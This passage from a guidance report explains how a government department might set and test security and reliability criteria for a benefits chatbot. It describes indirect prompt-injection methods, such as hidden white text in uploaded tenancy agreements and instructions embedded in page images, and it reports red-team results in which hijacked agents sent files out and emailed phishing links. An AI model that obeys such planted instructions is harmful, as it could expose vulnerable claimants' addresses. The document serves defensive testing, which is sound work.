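A claimant who misses an appeal loses as much whether the cause was a blurred scan or a hacker. The Irish guidelines distinguish two ways a system can become less reliable over time. In data drift, the inputs change, as with the self-employed claimants' invoices. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answer changes. If the government raised the savings limit, for example, claimants would ask about it in the same words as before, but an assistant with an out-of-date guidance page would keep giving the old figure.

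Other failures come from single inputs. A document the assistant misreads is more dangerous than one it can't read, because mistaking an 8 for a 3 can produce a confident answer based on the wrong income. Models also tend to do worse in languages for which they have little training text, and officials who don't speak the language may not notice. If a record contains no figure for a partner's earnings, the assistant might treat the gap as zero.

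If the supplier had an outage on payment day, claimants would all call the telephone line at once. A partial outage could be worse. If the claims database fails while the model keeps running, the assistant may give a general answer that sounds as if it had checked the claimant's file. If the supplier replaced the model without notice, the first sign of the change could be a run of complaints.

New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2023 to answer business owners' questions, is a well-documented example of unreliable government AI. Futurism's *Fight City Hall* reports that it wrongly told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) also found robustness problems. When auditors asked about business rubbish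 collection, the chatbot said it had no information, but when they asked the same question again, it gave a detailed answer.

Small changes in wording also affected the chatbot's answers. It gave no useful reply to a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but answered fully when auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response too. The auditors warned that this might most affect people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language, and a benefits department serves many people in both groups. City officials accepted that answers varied and attributed this to generative AI, but the auditors suggested that changes to the underlying data might also be responsible.

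The city claimed that the chatbot was more than 95 per cent accurate. Its auditors replied that the city had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked, and that dividing by questions gave between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent for August 2025. Whether the chatbot met the British operating model's 92 per cent threshold could therefore depend on the counting method.

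User feedback was just as hard to interpret. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August 2025, 50 were unhappy with it. The city preferred to count complaints as a share of all responses, which gave about 2 per cent, but this meant treating everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure could overstate dissatisfaction if annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating.

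In 2024 New York City's mayor kept the city's AI chatbot online while admitting that some of its answers were wrong, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city added disclaimers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down, as The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reports.

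### What Irish public bodies reported

A list of threats is of limited use if nobody can tell when one has occurred. NCSC-IE concluded from its survey and interviews that few Irish public bodies have monitoring designed for AI. It offered the survey to 77 people and received 12 replies, from eight government departments and four agencies. It doesn't state how many people it interviewed, and the published survey results include no count for monitoring, so the finding is plausible but hard to check.

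Eleven of the twelve respondents were concerned about "shadow AI", meaning staff use of tools that their organisation has not approved, and seven were very concerned. Their answers don't show how many staff use such tools. But a caseworker who pastes a claimant's letter into an unapproved chatbot sends personal data by a route that is missing from the project team's map of the benefits assistant. In half of the organisations, only some staff could use cloud-based language models. NCSC-IE considers this restriction a sensible precaution in some cases, but thinks that in others it increases the use of unapproved tools.

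The assessment also sets out an imagined scenario for each phase of a system's life:

| Phase | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Consultants choose a model for diplomatic analysis on cost and performance, and overlook its bias towards a foreign state | Skewed advice harms the country's standing |
| Development | State-sponsored hackers tamper with a medical diagnosis tool while a public body is building it | Patient data leaks and patients receive wrong diagnoses |
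| Deployment | A criminal takes over the agents that process tax filings | The state pays false refunds and loses taxpayer data |
| Maintenance | A disgruntled employee alters the data behind an electricity forecast | Some areas suffer power shortages and others overloads |
| End of life | Spies compromise a water-monitoring system that is due for retirement | False readings hide contamination |

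The scenarios show clearly that the danger begins before launch and continues after a system is replaced. For the benefits assistant, the last scenario shows the need to delete stored documents and close the database account when the service ends. But four of the five scenarios involve a deliberate attack and the other involves foreign influence, so a department that planned only from them would be prepared for hostile actors and might have no plan for a supplier's outage.

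### From threats to controls

SAFE-AI helps security teams match threats to controls. It draws on ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and divides a system into four elements: the environment (networks and computing power), the platform (the application and its software), the model, and the data used to train it. For each threat, Kressel and colleagues describe the concern, list the relevant controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue under each element, and state the residual risk. They identify 100 controls that AI may affect, which makes the framework a useful stopgap while NIST's overlays remain unfinished.

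For indirect prompt injection they list six controls, all under the platform. Applied to the benefits assistant, these might mean:

- Least privilege: the lookup returns only the fields that a question requires.
- Input validation: the application rejects unexpected file types and removes text that a human reader couldn't see.
- Malicious code protection: software scans each upload before the model reads it.
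- System monitoring: the security team receives an alert about unusual lookups.
- Audit record review: someone regularly examines the logs for leaks that the alerts missed.
- Access restrictions for change: only authorised staff can alter the assistant's instructions and settings.

These controls are not equally strong. Input validation works best when the input has a predictable format, such as a date or a claim number. A tenancy agreement can contain almost any sentence, and a malicious instruction may look like an ordinary clause. Monitoring may detect a leak only after the address has been disclosed. Least privilege limits the damage even if nobody recognises the attack, so the department should put it in place first. SAFE-AI doesn't list least privilege for direct prompt injection, but the department should apply it there too, because a typed instruction could expose the same records.

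Kressel and colleagues also point out that the buyer and provider of an AI service usually share responsibility for its controls. The department should record who is responsible for each control. For example, the provider might patch the servers that run the model, while the department restricts the lookup.

SAFE-AI dates from April 2025. CTID, MITRE's centre for research on cyber threats, reports that ATLAS has since gained new techniques and case studies, so a team should also check the current ATLAS catalogue. SAFE-AI leaves reliability out of its scope. The UK Government toolkit helps with this through questions about how a system performs in "less than ideal conditions" and what happens if a third party fails, but the team has to find its own control for each answer.

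### The threats to the benefits assistant

The table below lists the main threats and failures for the benefits assistant. Hidden instructions in uploaded documents come first because they need the closest attention. The attacker needs little technical skill and may not need an account, since an innocent claimant can upload the document. The Brazilian cases show that people with ordinary disputes will try hiding instructions in documents. A successful attack could reveal where someone is hiding, and no available control can rule out such an attack.

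| Threat or failure | How it could happen | Possible harm | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden instructions in an uploaded document** | Someone plants text in a tenancy agreement that a claimant uploads | The assistant reveals another person's details or misstates a deadline | Conventional code restricts each lookup to the signed-in claimant and the fields needed |
| Direct prompt injection | A user types instructions meant to override the department's | The assistant gives a false answer or exposes private data | The same lookup limits, with no secrets in the assistant's instructions |
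| Poisoned guidance | Someone with editing rights alters a page | Many claimants get the same wrong answer | A second person approves every change |
| Doctored payslip | A claimant alters figures to mislead the software | The assistant misstates the claimant's income | A caseworker checks the document before any decision |
| Extraction of training data | The supplier trains its model on claimants' chats | Other users draw out personal details | The contract forbids training, and staff check the settings |
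| Compromised supplier | Malicious software enters the model service | Attackers steal data or change answers | The supplier must report incidents, and the department can disconnect the service |
| Changed claimants or rules | New groups apply, or a limit rises | Answers become wrong without any visible fault | Staff update the guidance and test new kinds of case |
| Poor scan, rare language or missing data | The assistant guesses instead of reporting a problem | A claimant relies on a wrong answer | The assistant states what it can't read or find and offers a human adviser |
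| Outage or silent model update | The supplier's service fails or changes without notice | Claimants get no answer, or a worse one | Telephone cover, notice of changes in the contract, and fresh tests after each change |

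## Writing criteria that a system can pass or fail

A list of threats identifies what the department has to control, and acceptance criteria define how well it has to do so. The Digital Transformation Agency says these criteria should be "specific, objective and verifiable". "The assistant must be secure" meets none of these requirements. It doesn't name a harm, two competent testers could reach opposite verdicts on it, and no test result could prove it false.

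### The parts of a criterion

The Australian guidance doesn't prescribe a format. But if testers are to apply a criterion without asking its author what it meant, it needs seven parts:

- Harm: what would happen, and to whom. "A stranger learns where a claimant lives" is more useful than "data breach".
- Measure: what the testers count. For attacks this is usually the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their aim.
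- Threshold: the value that separates a pass from a fail.
- Test conditions: the version of the system, the kinds of document and attack, and what the testers know about the defences.
- Amount of evidence: how many trials the testers must run, and how many failures they may see.
- Owner: the named person who makes sure the test happens and keeps the criterion up to date.
- Consequence of failure: what the department will do if the system misses the threshold.

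The measure has to specify in advance how testers score borderline cases. If a hidden instruction makes the benefits assistant give out a postcode but not a house number, one tester might record a successful attack and another a near miss. A postcode could be enough to find someone in hiding, so the department should count its disclosure as a successful attack.

Security can easily end up without a pass threshold. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework that testers from several British departments reviewed, gives a sample scorecard for an imaginary system. The system has to reach 90 per cent accuracy, respond within a second and show no significant disparity above 3 per cent. The security entry reports two vulnerabilities and a bug to fix but sets no limit, so a reader can't tell whether one vulnerability would have been a pass.

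Along with each threshold, the department should agree in advance what happens if a system fails it. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), thresholds are meaningful only if they are connected to decisions.

A single measure can also mislead. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Similarly, a benefits assistant that refused every upload would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) tells agencies to select several complementary metrics for this reason. A security criterion therefore needs a second criterion that checks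 whether the assistant still does its job.

### Three vague requirements rewritten

The table turns three phrases that could appear in any contract into criteria for the benefits assistant. The figures are illustrative.

| Part | "Resilient to attack" | "Performs reliably" | "Appropriate security measures" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Hidden instructions in an upload expose another person's details | A claimant misses an appeal because the assistant misread a poor scan | The assistant retrieves data it doesn't need |
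| Measure | Attack success rate, counting any detail that identifies or locates someone else | Share of letters for which the assistant states a wrong deadline | Whether the lookup can return a record or field outside the approved list |
| Threshold | At most 0.2 per cent | At most 1 per cent, with a deadline given for at least 90 per cent of the letters | No exceptions |
| Test conditions | Launch version, with varied documents written by people who didn't build it | Letters with known deadlines that a person can still read, but creased, blurred or badly lit | Launch permissions, tested directly without going through the model |
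| Evidence | 1,500 attacks, none successful | 1,000 letters, at most four wrong deadlines | Every permission checked, and checked again after each change |
| Owner | Head of security | Head of appeals | Manager of the claims database |
| Consequence of failure | Uploads stay switched off | The assistant passes questions about appeals to a human adviser | The record lookup stays switched off |

"Performs reliably" becomes a robustness criterion under which a wrong deadline is a failure, but an honest statement that the assistant can't read the letter is not. The 90 per cent requirement stops the assistant from passing by giving up on every difficult scan. Four wrong deadlines in 1,000 letters would be a rate of 0.4 per cent, but the true rate could be higher because the letters are only a sample. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it could be as high as just over 0.9 per cent, which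 is still within the limit.

To justify the 1 per cent, the department could give the same letters to its telephone advisers. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends comparing a system with a manual process or an older system when nobody can specify every correct output in advance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that testers who use a human baseline must decide, among other things, whether to use the average person or the best one. They also argue that a system that replaces experts may need to outperform them, while one that supplements an existing service may not. The benefits assistant is officially a supplement, but a claimant who receives a wrong date stated confidently has no reason to ring an adviser and check.

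The least-permission rule replaces "appropriate security measures" with a yes-or-no control, which the system fails if it has access to even one forbidden field. The department should prefer this kind of criterion wherever ordinary code can enforce it. The attack test is still needed because, if an approved field includes a former partner's address, only the model's behaviour can keep the reader from seeing it.

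### Why risk appetite is not yet a criterion

A department might hope to skip this work by pointing to its risk appetite. The UK Government toolkit asks for "clearly defined and measurable" levels of appetite, but its five samples for security fall short of that:

| Level | Attitude to security risks | Security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | "No tolerance" | None specified |
| Minimal | "Minimal risk appetite" | "Stringent" |
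| Cautious | Accepts "limited" risks to support business needs | "Appropriate", with steps varied according to risk and cost |
| Open | "Cautious acceptance" of risks to support business needs | The same as for Cautious |
| Eager | "Willing to accept" risks to support business needs | The same as for Cautious |

Cautious, Open and Eager overlap, so if hidden instructions succeeded in 1 per cent of tests, the result could fit all three levels. At the strict end, however, "no tolerance" for prompt injection rules out any assistant that reads claimants' documents, since some risk always remains.

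The samples for technical robustness are even less helpful. At the Eager level, agile delivery "is embraced over secure by design principles", which describes how projects are run without indicating how often the finished system may fail.

The toolkit intends boards to write their own wording. A board could say, for example, that it will accept a chance of less than 5 per cent, in any year, that hidden instructions in an upload expose another person's details. This risk appetite is measurable, but it isn't an acceptance criterion because nobody can observe a year of attacks before launch. The department can work out a criterion from it.

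### From a yearly risk to a rate per attack

The calculation needs one more input, the number of serious attempts to expect. Assume that people will make 20 a year, and that each has the same chance of success, whatever happened to the others. Call that chance *p*. The chance that all 20 attempts fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 20 times, and the board wants this to be at least 95 per cent:

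(1 − *p*)^20 ≥ 0.95

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.0026, or about 0.26 per cent

The department rounds this down to a threshold of 0.2 per cent, or one success in 500 attempts. At that rate, the yearly chance of at least one success would be about 3.9 per cent, slightly below the board's limit.

The 5 per cent figure is a choice about how much harm to tolerate. The UK toolkit offers a loose precedent. It labels events with a likelihood below 5 per cent "rare", the lowest of its five bands, but doesn't specify a period. Someone hiding from a violent partner might reasonably think a 5 per cent chance each year is too high. For a 1 per cent yearly chance, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.05 per cent per attempt.

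### How many clean trials are enough

A low attack success rate is hard to demonstrate, because a test with no successes may have been too short. If the true rate were 0.2 per cent, a test of 100 attacks would produce no successes about four times in five.

By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To bring that bound down to 0.2 per cent, the department needs about 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were 0.2 per cent or more, an assistant would pass all 1,500 trials at most about 5 per cent of the time. The chance that an assistant that passes is secure also depends on how likely it was to be secure before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent.

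Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to public safety tests. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, gives an upper bound of 0.57 per cent, nearly three times the assistant's threshold. A clean result on 2,100 prompts gives 0.14 per cent, which would be enough. Kaur argues that developers should publish these bounds instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs.

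Good systems can also fail this test. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, half the permitted maximum, would get through 1,500 attacks without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. A fail therefore means that the department hasn't shown the rate is low enough, not that it has shown the rate is too high. To give a good system a somewhat better chance, the department can run about 2,400 attacks and allow one success, which supports the same 0.2 per cent limit. It has to choose between the two designs before testing begins.

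The 95 per cent level is a convention. Kaur instead bases the amount of evidence required on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose an official considers launching an unsafe system 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts out thinking the assistant equally likely to have an unacceptable failure rate of 0.2 per cent or an acceptable one of 0.1 per cent. Under Kaur's formula, the official would need about 4,600 clean trials, roughly three times the number from the rule of three. A department that thinks a leaked address is far worse than a late launch should therefore consider a longer test.

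### What the calculation hides

The figure of 20 attempts is a guess. A department with no history of such attacks has little to base it on, and the Brazilian court cases include only the attempts that somebody caught. If there were 200 attempts a year, a success rate of 0.2 per cent would make the yearly chance of a leak about 33 per cent. As a rough guide, keeping that chance below 5 per cent requires 58 clean trials for every attempt the department expects in a year, or nearly 12,000 trials for 200 attempts.

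Real attempts aren't independent either. When one person finds wording that works, others can copy it. For a given average success rate, copying makes a year with no leaks more likely, but it also tends to make leaks cluster. The yearly chance of at least one leak would then look reassuring but would be a poor guide to how many people leaks could harm in a bad year.

Test attacks have a similar problem because testers often write a few dozen documents and produce variations on each, and an assistant that resists one version will probably resist the others. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard formula that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations in a family and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree. If the 1,500 documents came from 60 templates with 25 variations each, and *ρ* were only 0.1, they would count as about 440 independent trials.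 The upper bound would rise to roughly 0.7 per cent, and the yearly chance of a leak at that rate to about 13 per cent. The adjustment is approximate, but it shows why the criterion should specify varied documents as well as a total.

Uploading the same document repeatedly doesn't solve this. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe output with a one-in-a-million probability, which testers would be unlikely to see if they generated ten answers per prompt. The paper also warns that a model's outputs are not always independent.

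The test's most serious omission is attackers who adapt. Someone whose first tenancy agreement fails can study the assistant's reply, reword the hidden text and upload it again. Even if the attacker never improved, 100 tries with a 0.2 per cent chance each would give about an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. Attackers probably do improve with practice, and an average over 1,500 documents can hide one technique that works nearly every time. A clean result limits the success rate only for attacks like those in the test.

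Counting each of an adaptive attacker's probes as a separate trial would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If an expert sends 100 probes, each shaped by the previous reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. Running 1,500 adaptive trials would therefore take 1,500 separate campaigns, which no department could afford.

But a few campaigns can be informative if they reliably separate weak systems from strong ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign has a 90 per cent chance of breaking an unacceptable system and a 10 per cent chance of breaking an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold. If the campaign would also break 85 per cent of acceptable systems, its failure raises those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

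The department could therefore add a second criterion for adaptive attacks. Three independent teams might each have a week to try to extract another person's details, and the assistant would pass if all three failed. Each team would also have to break a deliberately weakened copy of the assistant, loaded with invented records, to show that it could find a weakness when one existed. Kaur calls this check a positive control. Kaur concedes that it is harder to estimate how often a team would break an acceptable system, so this criterion rests on more judgement than the first.

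### Numbers and expert judgement

The 0.2 per cent rests on many assumptions, so a sceptic might prefer to let experienced security testers decide whether the assistant is good enough. Testers can notice things a success rate leaves out. For instance, a tester might see that the assistant nearly revealed an address and that a slightly different document would probably have made it do so. Testers can also recognise that leaking the location of a refuge is far worse than leaking a landlord's name, even though each adds one to the count.

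Numbers can also make a weak standard look rigorous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose criteria for deployment include answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, and being dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A system can pass or fail both, but a model that was dishonest in 49 per cent of cases would pass the second, and it's hard to see what harm that criterion controls. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has an example in which a system is acceptable because its risk score is 0.18 and the organisation's threshold is 0.25. The arithmetic is correct, but a person affected by the system would want to know what a score of 0.25 means.

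Numerical criteria are useful because other people can check them. An auditor who thinks 20 attempts a year is too low can put in 50 and see the limit fall to about 0.1 per cent. If a panel of experts instead declares the assistant "sufficiently secure", the auditor can ask about their qualifications but can't easily find the error in their reasoning. Experts who work alongside the project team may also find it hard to fail a system the week before launch. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that established risk management standards usually base acceptance criteria on explicit methods for working out tolerable risk, whereas developers of the most advanced AI mostly rely on capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards). Government departments don't have long failure records for chatbots, so they can't expect the precision of an older industry,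 but they can follow its practice of showing how a limit was set.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds can't work across the many uses the EU's AI Act covers, because setting a threshold means deciding how much harm is tolerable in a particular setting. For the same reason, engineers shouldn't make that decision alone. They can calculate what a 5 per cent yearly risk implies, but the board should set the figure, preferably after hearing from people who would bear the harm.

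The most defensible arrangement lets experts fail an assistant that met every numerical threshold if they can describe a realistic attack that the test missed, but doesn't let them pass one that failed to meet a threshold. If the department still wants to launch a failed assistant, a named official should accept the risk openly instead of asking the experts to reinterpret the result.

### Setting the threshold before seeing the results

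Suppose the department ran its 1,500 attacks without first setting a limit, and four succeeded, a rate of about 0.27 per cent. Someone would soon suggest 0.3 per cent as a sensible threshold. Someone else might argue that two of the four documents were unrealistic and shouldn't count. Either argument might be sincere and even right, but nobody could tell how much the wish to launch the system had influenced it.

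Rerunning a failed test can weaken a criterion as much as relaxing its limit. An assistant with a true attack success rate of 0.2 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of withstanding all 1,500 attacks in a test. If the team could run the whole test five times and report the best result, that chance would rise to more than one in five, without any improvement in the assistant.

Boban's framework has teams document their performance targets at the planning stage, as the benchmark for later tests. Kaur goes further and recommends registering the harms, sampling strategy and decision criteria before the deployment decision, to create a public record. The EU's AI Act will make part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems once its postponed rules apply. Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's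 purpose.

A limit set in advance can still be wrong. The security team might learn after the test that a neighbouring department receives 100 attempts a year, which would make 0.2 per cent too loose. The department should then change the limit, keep the old figure and the reason for the change on file, and test again with documents that nobody has used to tune the assistant. A proposal to loosen the limit is more suspect just after a fail, and the department should approve it only for a reason that would have been as convincing after a pass.

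## Testing the system against its criteria

Once the department has recorded its thresholds, it can start testing the benefits assistant. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the framework whose sample scorecard set no limit for security, gives British testers a shared guide to this work. Departments can adapt it, and not every project needs every test, according to CDDO's blog post about the framework, *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025). However, a chatbot that can open claim records probably needs most of the tests.

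### Stages, roles and modules

The framework has seven stages: planning and design, data preparation, model development, validation and verification, operational readiness, deployment, and monitoring. When a department buys its model, the supplier does most of the data preparation and model development. The department then does most of its own pre-launch testing in two stages. During validation and verification, testers try the assistant on everything the criteria cover. During operational readiness, they check that staff can run it, notice problems and switch it off.

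The framework also separates "testing", which covers the whole system with its connections and screens, from "evaluation", which covers the model. The assistant needs both, because testing can reveal a faulty login that could leak records, and evaluation can reveal that the model gives claimants the wrong deadline.

Product managers plan the tests, test engineers design and run them, and data scientists assess the model. Policy, ethics and legal advisers review the evidence in their own fields, and the senior responsible owner or a governance board decides whether to launch. External assessors take part only "where applicable", which should include any chatbot that can look up where people live.

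The tests themselves come in nine modules. The checks in the table are examples for the benefits assistant.

| Module | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| Data and input validation | The application rejects file types it can't process safely |
| Functionality | The assistant gives the right deadline for each kind of decision |
| Bias and fairness | Answers are as accurate in Polish as in English |
| Explainability and transparency | The guidance page that the assistant cites supports its answer |
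| Robustness and adversarial testing | The assistant ignores hidden instructions and copes with poor scans |
| Performance and efficiency | Replies still arrive quickly on payment day |
| System and integration | An answer about a claim matches the record in the database |
| User acceptance and ethical review | Claimants who read poorly can find a human adviser |
| Continuous monitoring | Staff get an alert when record lookups suddenly rise |

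### Fixing the version

A supplier may run several versions of a model under nearly the same name, with filters that customers can't see. In the prompt-injection tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a filter could block a request and route it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Anthropic sensibly tested this arrangement because users of its products get the same one. The results therefore apply to the two models and the filter together, and they don't cover a department's use of Fable 5.1 without the filter.

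Before testing starts, the project team should record the exact model version, the supplier's filters and any fallback model. It should also record the department's instructions to the model, the guidance pages, the lookup's permissions, the upload software, and the settings that control how much replies vary. Nobody should change any of these until testing ends. If testers find a fault too serious to leave, the team can fix it, but attacks run before the fix no longer count towards the 1,500 clean trials in the criterion, because they tested a different system.

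The supplier might still change the system without notice. An easy precaution is to ask it the same 50 questions every morning and look for a sudden shift in the answers. This would probably catch a new model, but it won't catch a subtle change.

Testers need records of invented claimants, because a successful attack on real records would leak real people's data. The invented records should include awkward cases, such as a joint claim that ended when one partner fled. The test copy of the chatbot needs the same permissions as the live service. Otherwise it will have access to less data, and the results won't show what the live service could reveal.

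### Testing the parts, then the whole

Testers start with individual components because faults are easier to trace there. They call the record lookup directly, without the model, and try another person's claim number, an expired login and the old joint claim. The British framework recommends testing rules at their exact boundaries, for example an income of exactly £20,000 where the rule requires less than £20,000. The same applies to deadlines, where an appeal sent on the last permitted day is a much better test than one sent a week early.

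Testers next examine the software that converts uploads into input for the model. They upload a tenancy agreement containing an instruction in white text on a white background and check whether the instruction reaches the model. They then give the model the same instruction directly and check whether the model follows it.

Components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. CETaS's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), from a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, quotes a warning by Cobbe, Veale and Singh that statistical guarantees may not hold when systems are "composed together". Suppose the upload scanner checks a file's text, but the model works from a picture of the page. The scanner passes its test by catching every instruction typed into the text, and the model passes by handling every ordinary letter correctly. An instruction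 inside the picture would still get past the scanner, and nobody has tested whether the model would follow it.

The whole-system tests should go through the public website, with the login, permissions and filters that will apply to claimants. Testers should also make parts of the system fail on purpose. For example, if they disconnect the claims database while the model keeps running, the assistant should tell the claimant that it can't access the record.

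The framework's operational acceptance test includes timing how long staff take to shut the system down completely. If the assistant started leaking addresses at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the shutdown time would largely determine how many people the leak harmed.

### Ordinary and degraded inputs

The baseline test uses ordinary questions, probably best taken from the department's telephone call records once staff have removed personal details. A random sample would consist mostly of simple questions about payment dates, so testers should also take a set number of questions on each hard topic, such as appeals and joint claims, and report those scores separately.

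To test degraded inputs, testers can take a letter with a known deadline and make worse copies of it, such as one that is creased, one photographed at an angle in bad light and one with a coffee stain near the date. Comparing the assistant's answer for each copy with its answer for the clean original shows whether the damage caused an error or the assistant would have misread the letter anyway. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, where an input is changed in a way that shouldn't alter the answer, as in the framework's example of a medical image whose brightness shifts by 5 per cent. Testers can also make a change that should alter the answer, such as putting a different deadline on the letter. If the assistant still gives the old deadline, it isn't using the date.

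Claimants will photograph their documents, so a test that uses only clean scans could easily miss errors that arise with photographs. The test also needs to include typed questions with reordered or misspelt words, because small changes in wording altered the New York City chatbot's answers.

### Running each test more than once

A model can reply differently to the same input, so testers run each input more than once. The earlier calculation gives the number of independent trials that a threshold requires. When Anthropic tested how Claude responds to harmful and legitimate coding requests, it ran each of 122 prompts ten times.

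Testers should keep the results for every question as well as the average, because different patterns of failure can produce the same average. Suppose they ask 100 questions ten times each, and 95 per cent of the answers are right. If five questions fail every time, staff can look for a fault in the guidance behind them. If every question fails about one time in twenty, there may be no page to correct, and any claimant who uses the assistant could get a wrong answer.

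### Why known attacks flatter a system

Running a published set of attacks is the quickest way to test for prompt injection, but it usually makes a system look more secure than it is. Suppliers may have trained their models to resist those attacks. The attacks were also designed to defeat older systems, while a real attacker looks for whatever works on the particular system.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a January 2025 experiment that measured the difference. CAISI, the AI centre at the American government's standards agency NIST, tested agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. At the time, this model was among the most resistant to hijacking.

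The tests ran in AgentDojo, an environment that researchers at ETH Zurich built to simulate office work, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each scenario, the agent encounters data containing an attacker's instructions while doing a legitimate task. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI added three harmful tasks: running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with all three.

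The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The testers developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside, so the higher figure doesn't come from tailoring attacks to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the testers hadn't designed them for those settings.

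CAISI then tested repeated attempts. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent on one attempt to 80 per cent after 25 attempts at each task. If every attempt had carried an independent 57 per cent chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded on each task, so some tasks must have been much harder to trigger than others. A department therefore has to test repeated attempts directly, because it can't calculate a persistent attacker's chance of success from a single-attempt figure.

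Suppliers have replaced that model several times since, so its 81 per cent result cannot be applied to a system on sale today, but the gap in results between old and new attacks still matters.

### Measurements from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI developers in late 2025. In it, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a specified harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

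The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising in step with attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of effective attacks.

Even the lowest rate is above the benefits assistant's limit of 0.2 per cent, but the comparison is rough. The attackers could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger. A landlord with a grudge would have neither advantage, so this pushes the rate up. But the assistant fails as soon as it reveals an address, whether or not the claimant notices, so the competition's rule about concealment pushes the rate down. Participants also had only one turn per attack and couldn't respond to what the model said, which pushes it down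 further.

The developers have since released newer models, and Anthropic publishes test results for its own. The table includes some of Anthropic's results, as VentureBeat and The Decoder report them, next to the competition figures.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition, late 2025 | 8.5% of attempts | Dziemian and colleagues |
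| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition, late 2025 | 0.5% of attempts | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted environment, no safeguards | 0% over 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
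| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark | 2.8% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser tasks | 0% over 129 scenarios | The Decoder |

Newer models seem to resist attacks better. Opus 5's attack success rate was less than half of Opus 4.8's on the same benchmark, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 was its most robust model yet on that test. But the rows for Opus 4.6 show that resistance also depends heavily on the setting. The model resisted every attempt in a coding environment, but attacks succeeded most of the time on a graphical interface. Safeguards helped there, but an attacker who kept trying still succeeded more often than not. A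 department that saw only the coding result would not know about this weakness.

Opus 5 had no failures in the 129 scenarios, which is encouraging but limited evidence. If each scenario counted as one independent trial, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.3 per cent, more than ten times what the assistant's criterion allows.

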